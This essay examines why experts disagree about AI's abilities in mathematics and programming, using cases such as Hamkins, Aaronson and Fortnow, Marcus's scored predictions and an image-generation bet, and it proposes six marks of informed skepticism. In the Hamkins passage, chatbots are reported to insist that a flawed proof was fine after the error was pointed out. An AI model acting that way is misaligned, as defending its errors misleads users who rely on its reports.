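In *Large Language Models in Math*, written in August 2025 after three years of experimenting with language models, the mathematician Aaron Pixton found them helpful for writing code, searching the literature and typesetting, but not for proofs. The models he had tried included GPT-5 Thinking. A month later, Aaronson reported that the same model had supplied a key step in one of his proofs. Both men had plenty of experience and a current model, so the heavy users' argument gives no reason to believe one over the other.

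### Splitting the difference

Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they are about equally well informed on a question and equally good at judging it. David Christensen gives the example of two friends who each work out their share of a restaurant bill in their heads. Both are usually right, but this time one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their answer. Adam Elga defends a similar position, the equal-weight view. Before doing the sum, each friend would have said that if they disagreed, either was equally likely to be right, and the disagreement alone is no reason to change that estimate. People often take this to mean that peers should average their probabilities, although the view doesn't strictly require it.

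Thomas Kelly objects that this ignores the evidence the two people started with. On his total evidence view, both that evidence and a peer's opinion count. An error Pixton describes in a model's proof illustrates the point. The proof treated odd and even values of a number n separately, and the even case included the line "Since n/2 is odd", without accounting for multiples of 4. If one mathematician accepts this proof and another rejects it because of that line, they shouldn't settle on a 50% chance that it is valid, since the step fails for n = 4.

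Elga could reply that once someone mentions n = 4, both mathematicians have new evidence and no longer need to consider each other's reliability. The two views therefore differ most when neither person can show the other a mistake. People who disagree about AI can often publish their prompts and the answers they got, so they should compare those before comparing how confident they are.

### Combining two people's evidence

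Suppose two people start with a probability of 0.5 that a model can do a certain task, and each reaches 0.8 after seeing some evidence. Each person's evidence multiplied the odds by 4. If they ran independent tests, the two results together multiply the odds by 16, which gives a probability of 0.94. If they read the same transcript, they have one piece of evidence between them and should stay at 0.8. Averaging their probabilities gives 0.8 in both cases, which is too low when the tests were independent.

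Averaging can do worse when the two people disagree. In the earlier worked example, one checked success raised the probability from 0.5 to 0.95, and one casual failure lowered it to 0.38. If one person saw the success and another the failure, their combined evidence gives odds of about 12 to 1 (20 × 0.61).

| What the two people saw | Their probabilities | Average | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|
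| The same transcript | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Independent tests | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| A checked success and a casual failure | 0.95 and 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.92 |

In the last case, the person who saw the failure should nearly adopt the other person's opinion, while the other person should hardly change theirs. So asking what each person saw matters more than asking how sure they are.

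The calculation assumes that both people tested the same task, but Pixton and Aaronson tested different ones. Their reports are also more similar than they sound. Pixton complained that models "only use very standard techniques in uncreative ways", and the function that GPT-5 suggested to Aaronson was apparently a known technique too. The two men might have agreed completely about what GPT-5 did and still disagreed about whether it was useful.

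### Hamkins's "basically zero"

Joel David Hamkins, a set theorist and philosopher at Notre Dame, is the highest-rated user of MathOverflow, a site where research mathematicians answer each other's questions. In an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast released on December 31, 2025, he said that AI had given him "basically zero" help with mathematics (*Transcript for Infinity, Paradoxes, Gödel Incompleteness & the Mathematical Multiverse*). He had tried various systems, including "the paid models", but he named none of them, so nobody can repeat his tests. He typically got incorrect arguments, and when he pointed out the exact error, the reply was that the argument was fine. He said he would refuse to talk again to a person who did this.

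Hamkins limited his claim to current chatbots, excluding future systems and those tied to a proof checker such as Lean. He knew that several prominent mathematicians he greatly respected said AI helped them. This surprised him, and he wondered whether he was using it badly. He treated these mathematicians roughly as the equal-weight view recommends, but he also asked whether their evidence differed from his. Perhaps they had long conversations with the model and supplied the ideas themselves.

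That suspicion was reasonable at the time. In First Proof, a test of AI on unpublished research questions held in early 2026, companies used their best models and had many mathematicians on staff. The journalist Joseph Howlett said in Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* that outsiders couldn't see how the companies had worked and sometimes couldn't read the full transcripts.

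It explains later results much less well. Aaronson reported that the model behind OpenAI's October papers had made a single attempt of about three hours at each problem. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the minimum-weight network connecting a set of points, a problem that had been open for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes their statement that AI had generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention".

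Hamkins gave another reason for doubt, that a language model's output is meant to sound like a proof. As an undergraduate, he typed his homework in LaTeX, the typesetting software mathematicians use, and it looked so much like a textbook that he stopped noticing his mistakes and got terrible grades. This is a good reason to check AI proofs carefully, and Pixton had seen mathematicians post AI proofs that impressed them but turned out to be wrong. But Hamkins's argument, like others based on how models work, doesn't show how often the proofs are wrong.

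Fridman answered from his experience of programming. He said that giving a model enough information is a skill, that he had improved at it, and that a patient user gets more inspiration than answers from the model. He admitted that models have far more programming than mathematics to learn from. Hamkins guessed that they had also learned from his MathOverflow answers.

### Mathematicians who changed their minds

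Other mathematicians were already becoming more impressed. Haggstrom notes in *A paradigm shift in mathematics* that within two months of GPT-5's release in August 2025, Terence Tao, like Aaronson, had announced a result to which it contributed key insights. Knuth revised his opinion in the spring of 2026. That May, Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, judged what ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had found for him in under two hours equal to "a perfectly reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD", as Logic Matters' *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs* (2026) reports.

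Lance Fortnow, who studies how much time and memory computers need to solve problems, is an especially clear case because he had published his earlier view. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In December 2025 he had AI write a paper about a small theorem of his and said that it felt like working with a graduate student (Fortnow 2025). Eleven months later, in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he admitted that he had failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years.

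By the end of November 2026, AI had proved much more than the participants in these exchanges were discussing a year earlier. It had settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that AI also proved a conjecture about quantum computing that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. AI had also proved a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code.

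All this shows that "basically zero" would badly misdescribe what AI can do in mathematics now, though it isn't evidence that Hamkins misreported what happened to him in 2025.

### Where the differences come from

People's experiences differ partly because their fields do, as Karpathy argued. Hamkins found AI useless for proofs but "amazingly powerful and helpful" for things like programming and image generation. This is a better comparison than most because one person made all the judgments at about the same time. Branches of mathematics may differ too. In *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research*, Kearns and Roth (2026) report that in their own area, machine learning theory, AI tools can write rigorous proofs from only a high-level sketch. But they wrote four months after Hamkins's interview appeared, so better models may explain some of the contrast.

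People also have different standards for "useful". In August 2026 Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medalist, wrote that frontier models were without question far better than he was at many mathematical tasks, yet in *Care for a little more AI?* (2026) he asked whether mathematicians need or should welcome the flood of AI proofs. The same month, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (2026) called AI models "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". Both assessments can be right, because a model can beat a mathematician at many tasks without being able to do the whole job.

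Part of a mathematician's job is understanding. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's remark that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. As a simple example, Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that he knows without a calculator that 131 times 137 isn't four million, because two odd numbers can't have an even product.

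The Unique Games proof shows how much this standard matters. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist married to Aaronson, had worked toward proving the conjecture since about 2009. When OpenAI released its proof, she texted him that it was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help. Someone who only wanted to know whether the conjecture was true could find out that day, but Moshkovitz spent weeks working out why it was true before she could explain the proof in a lecture.

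Tolerance for error also varies. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026), a mathematician who uses language models a lot, says he gives a promising argument to two or three other models and asks them to find mistakes. He then reads it critically himself rather than treating their agreement as a vote. The category theorist Emily Riehl is stricter about proofs that are too hard for people to understand. In Science Friday's *Could AI Make Mathematicians Obsolete?*, she says there is an argument for throwing such a proof in the garbage if it is written in ordinary language, and asking the AI for a formal one.

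Idrissi and Riehl could agree about how often models make mistakes and still work differently, because a mistake does more harm when nobody can find it. Checking also takes time. Pixton says that a human proof usually has a few places where an error is likely, but that every line of an AI proof is suspect. Suppose, with invented figures, that one AI proof in five is correct and that checking each takes two hours. Getting a correct proof then takes ten hours of checking on average, which is worthwhile for someone who has been stuck for a month but not for someone who could have proved the result in an afternoon.

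The effect of a user's skill is harder to isolate. In July 2026 a user asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to prove the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks, and told it to "spend at least 8 hours on this" before considering giving up. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that the model returned a proof after one hour. A user who let it give up early might have got nothing, but one success can't show that the instruction made the difference. Researchers could test the effect of skill by giving the same model and problems to people who report opposite experiences and comparing their results.

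Finally, people who agree about present systems can still disagree about future progress. At a dinner on November 19, 2026, another guest asked Aaronson whether AI was still several years from proving the Riemann hypothesis. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore, since AI had already proved a partial result. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says he woke up the next morning to news of the proof. Using the public models more would probably not have helped the other guest much, because those models had not proved the hypothesis.

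### Aaronson and Fortnow on P versus NP

The P versus NP problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Fortnow's example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some of these problems can't be solved quickly, but they disagree about how soon anyone will prove it.

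In June, Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) that neither people nor machines would prove P ≠ NP in his lifetime. A proof must rule out every fast method. Gasarch made up an absurd one that computes the eigenvalues of the friendship network and checks whether two in prime-numbered positions differ by more than a certain amount. It doesn't work, but a proof has to exclude it along with infinitely many others. Fortnow thinks nobody has a viable approach. A reader objected that Turing's proof about the halting problem also rules out infinitely many methods. Another replied that showing that no method works at all is much easier than showing that no fast one does.

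On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. It concerns the permanent of an n × n matrix A with entries aᵢⱼ,

PERM(A) = Σ a₁,σ(1) × a₂,σ(2) × … × aₙ,σ(n),

where the sum runs over every way σ of choosing one entry from each row and column. The determinant has the same terms, but half of them have a minus sign, and computers can calculate it quickly. Anthropic proved that any formula-like circuit of additions and multiplications for the permanent needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant c and large n. This grows faster than any power of n.

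Aaronson and Fortnow both wrote about the result the next day. It raised Aaronson's confidence that P ≠ NP from 95% to 96%, but he said nobody knew when a proof would come. That evening OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^2.25 steps at best. Aaronson had never expected a proof that the exponent is above 2 to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he now felt "in my bones" that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

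Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the most important result of the year in his field but wrote in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that P versus NP remained "far out of reach for man or machine". VP ≠ VNP concerns circuits that only add and multiply, which may be much weaker than ordinary computers, so a method that works against them may not carry over to P versus NP. He compared pointing language models at P versus NP to having many cavemen work together to get to the moon in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (December 3, 2026). A reader, Patrick, replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of mathematical research in months, and asked how anyone could be confident that this wouldn't be enough.

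Aaronson and Fortnow are about as close to being peers as people in this dispute get. Both are experts on the problem, use AI in their work, and have seen the same published proofs, but they disagree about what the proofs show. Aaronson is impressed by how quickly AI is solving problems he thought were almost as hard as this one, while Fortnow looks for a technique that would work on it and doesn't see one.

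Fortnow's argument seems stronger against a proof next year than against one in his lifetime. He started graduate school in 1985, so his prediction probably covers a few decades, and he admits he didn't foresee the last five years. A proof in 2040 would show that Fortnow was wrong, but it would do little to vindicate Aaronson, who gave no date.

Further use of AI could correct some of these experts' beliefs. In June, Fortnow complained that he couldn't get an AI to write a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P. By October, OpenAI had released a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is also about how hard problems are. His complaint was out of date, but his main argument, that nobody has the right technique, never depended on it.

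A checked proof that P ≠ NP would immediately end the argument between Aaronson and Fortnow, but watching today's models fail to find one would settle almost nothing, since both men know that nobody has succeeded yet. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of finding a proof each month if Aaronson is right, and practically none if Fortnow is right. These figures are invented, and Aaronson might well reject them. Someone who started out undecided would lower the probability that Aaronson is right only to 0.47 after one month without a proof, and to 0.22 after a year.

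Easier problems could give an answer sooner. In June Fortnow named two that he called "galactically simpler" than P versus NP and predicted that people who tried them would fail too. One is to show that ordinary programs can do in less than exponential time whatever fast programs can do with random numbers. The other is to show that no program can solve a standard logic puzzle called SAT in time proportional to the square of the puzzle's length. OpenAI's October release included a result related to the first problem, for programs with very little memory, but Aaronson noticed that the strongest version was missing, "surely not for lack of trying". Fortnow will have much less reason to say that P versus NP is out of reach if AI proves either statement. Aaronson will have a reason to doubt his intuition if several new generations of models solve the problems around these two but leave both unproved.

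## Telling informed skepticism from uninformed skepticism

Fortnow's doubts about a proof that P ≠ NP are clearly informed, partly because he uses AI in his work. He has also admitted a past mistake in print and named results that would count against his view, which a critic could do without ever having used a chatbot.

Skepticism about AI is informed if it rests on current evidence about the particular claim in dispute, presented so that other people can check it. The skeptic doesn't need to have used the AI personally, because the evidence can come from other people's tests, as Knuth's did. The skeptic also doesn't need to agree with enthusiasts, or even to be right. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance on good evidence can have judged well even if the event happens.

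### Six marks

An informed skeptic names the task, the model, its version and the date. Without these details, nobody can repeat a failed test or tell whether the result is out of date.

An informed skeptic also reports how many prompts they tried and how they chose their examples. If a model fails 5% of the time, someone who tries 100 prompts will have about five failures to publish, and readers who see only those can't tell them from five failures by a model that always fails. Strohmaier, in *Suggestions for Better AI Criticism*, advises critics to treat a model's answers as a distribution and to say which part of it their examples come from. The computer scientist Ernest Davis did this briefly in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), where he called his results "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically" and mentioned leaving out about ten correct answers to prompts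 about one story.

A skeptic who says that people do better than AI needs evidence about people. Marcus complained that an image generator asked for a horse riding an astronaut drew an astronaut riding a horse. A reader of The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* bet that about half of all people would draw the same thing. That was also a guess, but asking a hundred volunteers to draw the scene would test it.

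An informed skeptic addresses the strongest evidence on the other side. AI abilities are so uneven that people can find examples to support almost any opinion of them. In *I Think You Might Be Fooling Yourself With AI* (July 2026), Louwrentius cited METR's finding of a 19% slowdown and wrote that he knew of no independent evidence that AI makes people more productive. METR had published its more favorable follow-up five months earlier. Louwrentius, who avoids AI on ethical grounds, added the follow-up in a postscript after readers responded. His main point, that programmers misjudge their own speed, still holds after the follow-up, and he was open about his bias.

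He also said that Ed Zitron's reporting had influenced him a lot. Goldman advises readers who rely on someone else's judgment to look at that person's record. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025, and in the first half of 2026 it was 30% higher than a year earlier.

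Finally, an informed skeptic says what evidence would count against their view, and changes the view if that evidence appears. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) shows a forecaster doing both. She chose five categories, including video games and mathematics, and named two tasks in each. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. In August she checked all ten and concluded that some of her forecasts had been too conservative.

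Strohmaier accepts that critics can sometimes reasonably move the goalposts, provided they explain why the old ones failed to capture what mattered. In 2022 the writer Erik Hoel accused Marcus of moving them without a good reason. Marcus had written in 2012 that deep learning, the method behind today's models, had no obvious way of performing logical inferences, and Hoel pointed out that Google's PaLM model now did well on tests of logical inference. Marcus replied that his goalposts had not moved, because a model can do well on a benchmark by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions. He may have been right about those benchmarks, but a critic who gives this reply should also say what score, on what sort of new question, would be good enough.

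Some marks don't apply to every claim. For example, someone forecasting a company's revenue has no prompts to count. A missing mark is a reason to give a claim less weight, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

### Marcus and Davis on GPT-3

In the summer of 2020, Marcus and Davis wanted to test GPT-3, but OpenAI would not give them access, so a colleague who had it, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), published in MIT Technology Review, presented six failures. In one, a thirsty person adds a little grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, the host of a dinner party can't get a table through a doorway, and GPT-3 had the host saw the door in half.

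The article linked to a full log, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, in which Marcus and Davis listed all 157 tests with their settings and a verdict on each. They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers, and called these numbers "essentially meaningless". They had designed the prompts to be hard and first tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt the game handled sensibly and kept no record of them, so nobody can work out how often GPT-3 would have failed on the original set.

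They ran nearly every prompt at two settings, one that always gave GPT-3's most probable continuation and one that allowed some randomness. The sawn door came from the first setting. At the second, GPT-3 wrote that the host would have to take the table apart, which they marked as a success. GPT-3 had also succeeded at the other setting on another story printed as a failure, about stirring lemonade with a cigarette. Readers could find these successes in the log, but the article mentioned neither them nor the screening.

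Some of the marking was harsh too. In one test, a diner with no spoon tried to drink soup with his eyeglasses, and GPT-3 had him ask his neighbor to share a spoon. Marcus and Davis marked this answer wrong on the grounds that nobody does that in a restaurant.

They expected defenders to say that GPT-3 could solve the problems if someone reworded them, and reported one such case themselves. Given a longer prompt and a choice between "dangerous" and "safe", GPT-3 called the juice mixture safe. Guessing would have given the same answer half the time. They replied that users can't know in advance which wording will work, which is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3. But they also wrote that GPT-3 learns "correlations between words, and nothing more". Their list of failures can't establish that, especially next to 71 successes. Like the octopus argument, this claim infers what a model can't do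 from how it learns.

Later models did much better on the prompts. In March 2022, *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* reported that questions which had produced nonsense now got sensible answers, and suggested that OpenAI was patching the failures one by one. That June the blogger Scott Alexander retested six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and a newer version got four of them clearly right, according to Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. Marcus conceded, in a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022), that for any given example "the probability of a correct answer has gone up".

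Davis reran the old prompts himself that month. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) warned that models improve on average but may lose the ability to solve a particular problem. After GPT-4 came out in 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that the model answered every question Alexander had collected from Marcus's criticisms.

Companies may have trained their models on the published prompts. A commenter on the GPT-4 post doubted that this explained much, because the critics' articles had mostly printed the wrong answers. Still, a new set of similar problems would have been a better test. Marcus and Davis gave good evidence that GPT-3 was unreliable, even without access to it. Their log is more open than most users' reports of success. Their article was less informative than the log, but far more people probably read it.

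### Marcus's predictions, scored

Marcus has also made dated predictions, which are easier to check than a claim about understanding. At the start of 2025, in *Review of past predictions*, he made 25 for the year, 17 of them with high confidence. A year later, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of those 17 as correct. The table groups similar items and omits one of the 17, which restated three earlier predictions.

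| Prediction for 2025 | Confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No artificial general intelligence (AGI) | High | Right |
| No system solves more than four of ten tasks he had set | High | Right |
| Under 10% of workers replaced; few radiologists replaced | High | Right on both |
| Driverless cars in only a modest number of cities; no humanoid robot as capable as the cartoon maid Rosie | High | Right on both |
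| Little or no profit from AI models | High | Right for most companies |
| Little US regulation; safety institutes without power to stop a model; more copyright suits; rising power use, rarely disclosed | High | Right, though all continued what was already happening |
| Unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors persist; OpenAI previews products long before release | High | Right, but he gave no figure that would have made them wrong |
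| Agents far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow uses | High | Depends on whether programming is a narrow use |
| No lasting technical lead; American and Chinese models converge | Medium | Mostly right |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora still gets physics wrong | Medium | Right, but again with no figure |
| Few adopt OpenAI's o3 model widely; companies deploy AI tentatively; "neurosymbolic" hybrids become much more prominent | Medium | Hard to score without a measure |
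| AI companies' valuations could well start to fall | Medium | Wrong |
| Perhaps a large cyberattack in which AI plays an important part; perhaps no "GPT-5 level" model | Low | Both depend on undefined terms |

*2025 in AI predictions*, which scored many people's forecasts, agreed with Marcus about the ten tasks. His record for the year is good, and better than that of the company leaders who promised far more. But predicting that problems will continue is easier than predicting when they will end. Apart from one of the ten tasks, none of his 25 predictions concerned mathematics, where AI soon surprised nearly everyone. His record is therefore a reason to listen to him about profits and robots, but it gives little support to his remark that Schmidt's forecast about the Millennium Prize problems was "pure fantasy".

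His predictions for 2026 have held up unevenly. He expected no AGI in 2026 or 2027, and by early December nobody had shown a system that met his standard for it. He said AI would be an issue in the midterm elections, and candidates of both parties campaigned on it. He expected household humanoid robots to be "all demo and very little product", and in September he quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that no deployed humanoid was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person. He also predicted more work on world models and neurosymbolic AI, but gave no way to measure it.

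His claim that 2025 would be known as the year of the "peak bubble" is harder to test, because he added that valuations might rise before they fell. Marcus (2026) argued in November, in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, that AI companies were still struggling to make a profit. He accepted that AI might be improving but doubted it was improving fast enough to justify the trillions invested. This claim concerns economic value, so it could be true even if AI proves many theorems.

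Marcus best stated what would count against him in a December 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and making a Nobel-caliber discovery with little or no human help. Marcus gives $2,000 to charity if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, and Brundage gives $20,000 if it can't. At those odds, Brundage needs at least a 91% chance of winning (20/22) to break even on average. Early forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

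The terms set a deadline, a panel of judges and a rough limit on the cost of each task. When a mathematician objected to the task about converting published proofs into checkable form, they specified 20 papers from different fields and required success on all 20.

In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote on September 2 that the number of these tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero", but he cited no tests. Later that month, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games in its better harness, and OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof. Anyone who repeats "approximately zero" now has to argue, for each task, why such results don't count. Judges might reasonably say that the games are simpler than a commercial video game, or that one proof doesn't shift a paradigm.

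### Alexander's bet on pictures

In June 2022, image generators often drew everything in a request but combined the elements wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander thought slightly better models would soon fix this. A reader called Vitor thought truly fixing it would be about as hard as building human-level AI, and offered to bet.

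Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of a bet on AI image generation. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would draw ten images for each of five prompts. Scott Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one or more of the ten images was right in every detail. If the bettors disagreed about the result, the writer Gwern would decide.

These terms tested capability more than reliability. Suppose a model draws each scene correctly one time in ten, and its attempts are independent. The chance of at least one correct image in ten is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The chance of doing so for at least three prompts out of five is about 77%, so this model would probably have won the bet for Alexander.

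Scott Alexander claimed to have won his three-year bet on AI progress after three months. Google's Imagen would not generate images of people, so he had replaced the people in his prompts with robots. In the Astral Codex Ten post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, he showed the best image for each prompt and gave Imagen three out of five, counting a robot in a small hat as a farmer. Readers objected, and raters at the data-labeling company Surge AI accepted only one of the images, a cat in a top hat. Alexander then withdrew his claim and waited.

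In January 2024 the same company gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. Google's Imagen 3 came closer late that year. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave it four, but Alexander, looking back after the bet had ended, gave a set of its December 2024 pictures three. He didn't accept that the fox was wearing lipstick. In June 2025 ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first try, far more than the terms required, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

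In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result but denied that AI had mastered composition. He pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years and might be in the training data. He then asked the same model for a new scene that included a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads, and it failed all four times. The model had also failed on a still harder prompt of Alexander's own. The bet showed that a model could draw five particular scenes, and Marcus was right that this fell short of mastery.

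Marcus predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He had found half a dozen in less than an hour, so he could make the prediction easy to check by promising to repeat the search then with the same time limit.

Vitor lost, but he did better on the six marks than many critics who have never been proved wrong. He named an ability, asked for help in turning his doubt into a test, and accepted a deadline and a judge.

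### Two programmers

In *Why I remain a skeptic* (August 2026), the programmer Barretto wrote that he still didn't use language models for anything he cared about. He argued mainly that, after four years, the software industry had "almost nothing to show for it". He said software had not become better, faster or more secure, and no new companies had displaced the old ones. He dismissed the research, saying that most studies either counted things like merged pull requests or were too small.

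These are fair objections to much of the research, including METR's small first trial, and the data on software releases partly support him. But he didn't name any studies, so readers can't tell which ones he had considered, and he didn't say how much improvement would change his mind.

Barretto also had some direct evidence. Large technology companies depend on several of his open-source libraries, and strangers send him AI-written code and security reports. He said most of the code was still rubbish, and that a frontier model had missed an obvious, important flaw that a hobbyist soon found. A maintainer like him sees the ordinary results of AI use, including ones nobody would advertise. However, he didn't name any models or give any counts.

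Barretto also conceded that AI-written code was becoming harder to recognize, which could bias his impression of its quality. Suppose he receives 20 AI-written changes, half of them good, and recognizes nine of the ten bad ones as AI-written but only three of the ten good ones. Only a quarter of the 12 he recognizes will be good. He acknowledged that he might be missing some but doubted that it happened much. He could find out by asking contributors whether they had used AI.

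*The skeptic's guide to generative AI assisted coding*, a February 2026 essay from the Combine Lab, which writes software for analyzing genetic data, is by someone who had been an outspoken skeptic. He had given early models the programming projects from his university classes, and they either failed or wrote code that he thought should embarrass an undergraduate. He writes that he tried again because programmers he respected, some of them former skeptics, had become more positive.

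He started with Claude Sonnet on the free plan and had it translate part of one of the lab's tools from the programming language C++ to Rust. The translation took a day, with some mistakes, and he thought it would have taken him a few days. He then used a $10-a-month plan to translate a larger program, SSHash, in about two days. He had long wanted that translation, and a student had started one about two years earlier but hadn't finished it. Finally, he paid for a stronger plan and used Claude Code with Opus 4.6 to translate piscem, which matches fragments of genetic sequence to a reference.

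He checked that translation by running the old and new versions on the same data, and their results agreed completely. At one point a single fragment matched in the old program but not in the new one. Claude traced the difference to a rare bug in the old, human-written program.

The essay also describes Claude's mistakes. Claude introduced a bug in code that runs several tasks at once, and replaced an efficient data structure with a slower one for no apparent reason. The author caught both because he knew the field, and he worries that novices wouldn't. He estimates that the work took two days instead of a month or so. METR's developers got this kind of estimate wrong, but his error would have to be large to explain the whole gap. Translating an existing program also suits AI, because the original shows what the right output is. The essay is good evidence that an expert can get a lot of translation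 done this way, and weaker evidence about designing something new.

He still thinks his earlier opinion was right about the earlier models, and he remains troubled by copyright and by students who use AI instead of learning. Using better models changed his mind about what AI could do but gave him no reason to drop those objections.

### An enthusiast's forecast

The same marks apply to praise. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He named a task and a deadline, so people could check the forecast, but he didn't say whose code he meant or whether discarded code would count. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress*, a September 2025 post, called the forecast "definitively false". It estimated that AI was generating about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of what went into production. *2025 in AI predictions* also marked it false and added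 that lines of code were the wrong thing to count.

Amodei's forecast at least had a date, so it could be proved wrong. Musk said in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one person around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted superhuman ability at everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus complained that Musk had quietly moved the date, and said he had twice offered Musk a million-dollar bet and got no reply.

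### When use and method come apart

Amodei and Musk both run companies that build frontier models, so lack of access can't explain their forecasts. Hamkins, who found AI useless for proofs, had also used paid models but didn't say which ones. Marcus and Davis had to send their prompts through a colleague, but they published every prompt, setting and answer.

| Case | Use of AI | Main claim | How testable | Outcome |
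|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis, 2020 | Through a colleague | GPT-3 is unreliable and understands nothing | High for reliability, low for understanding | Later models solved many of the same problems |
| Marcus, predictions for 2025 | Not the basis of the forecasts | AI's limits and losses will continue | Mixed | Mostly right |
| Vitor, 2022 | Not the basis of the bet | Image models won't soon combine details correctly | High | Lost the bet |
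| Barretto, 2026 | Little, but receives AI-written code | AI doesn't help build serious software | Low | Unsettled |
| COMBINE-lab, 2026 | Extensive | AI can translate complex programs under expert guidance | High | Former skeptic changed his mind |
| Amodei, 2025 | Runs an AI company | AI will write 90% of code within six months | Fairly high | Wrong |

A skeptic can also combine first-hand use with good method. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a writer tried current tools on parts of his own job and recorded what went wrong. Claude Code, for example, built a working web interface for an economic model but filled it with factual errors and left pieces out. He gives AI a 10% chance of succeeding at this task on its first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027. He admits that he could have done much more to help the AI, but he wanted to test it the way he normally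 works. His result is therefore better evidence of how useful AI was to him than of the most it could do, and he can check his forecast by running the same task on each new model.
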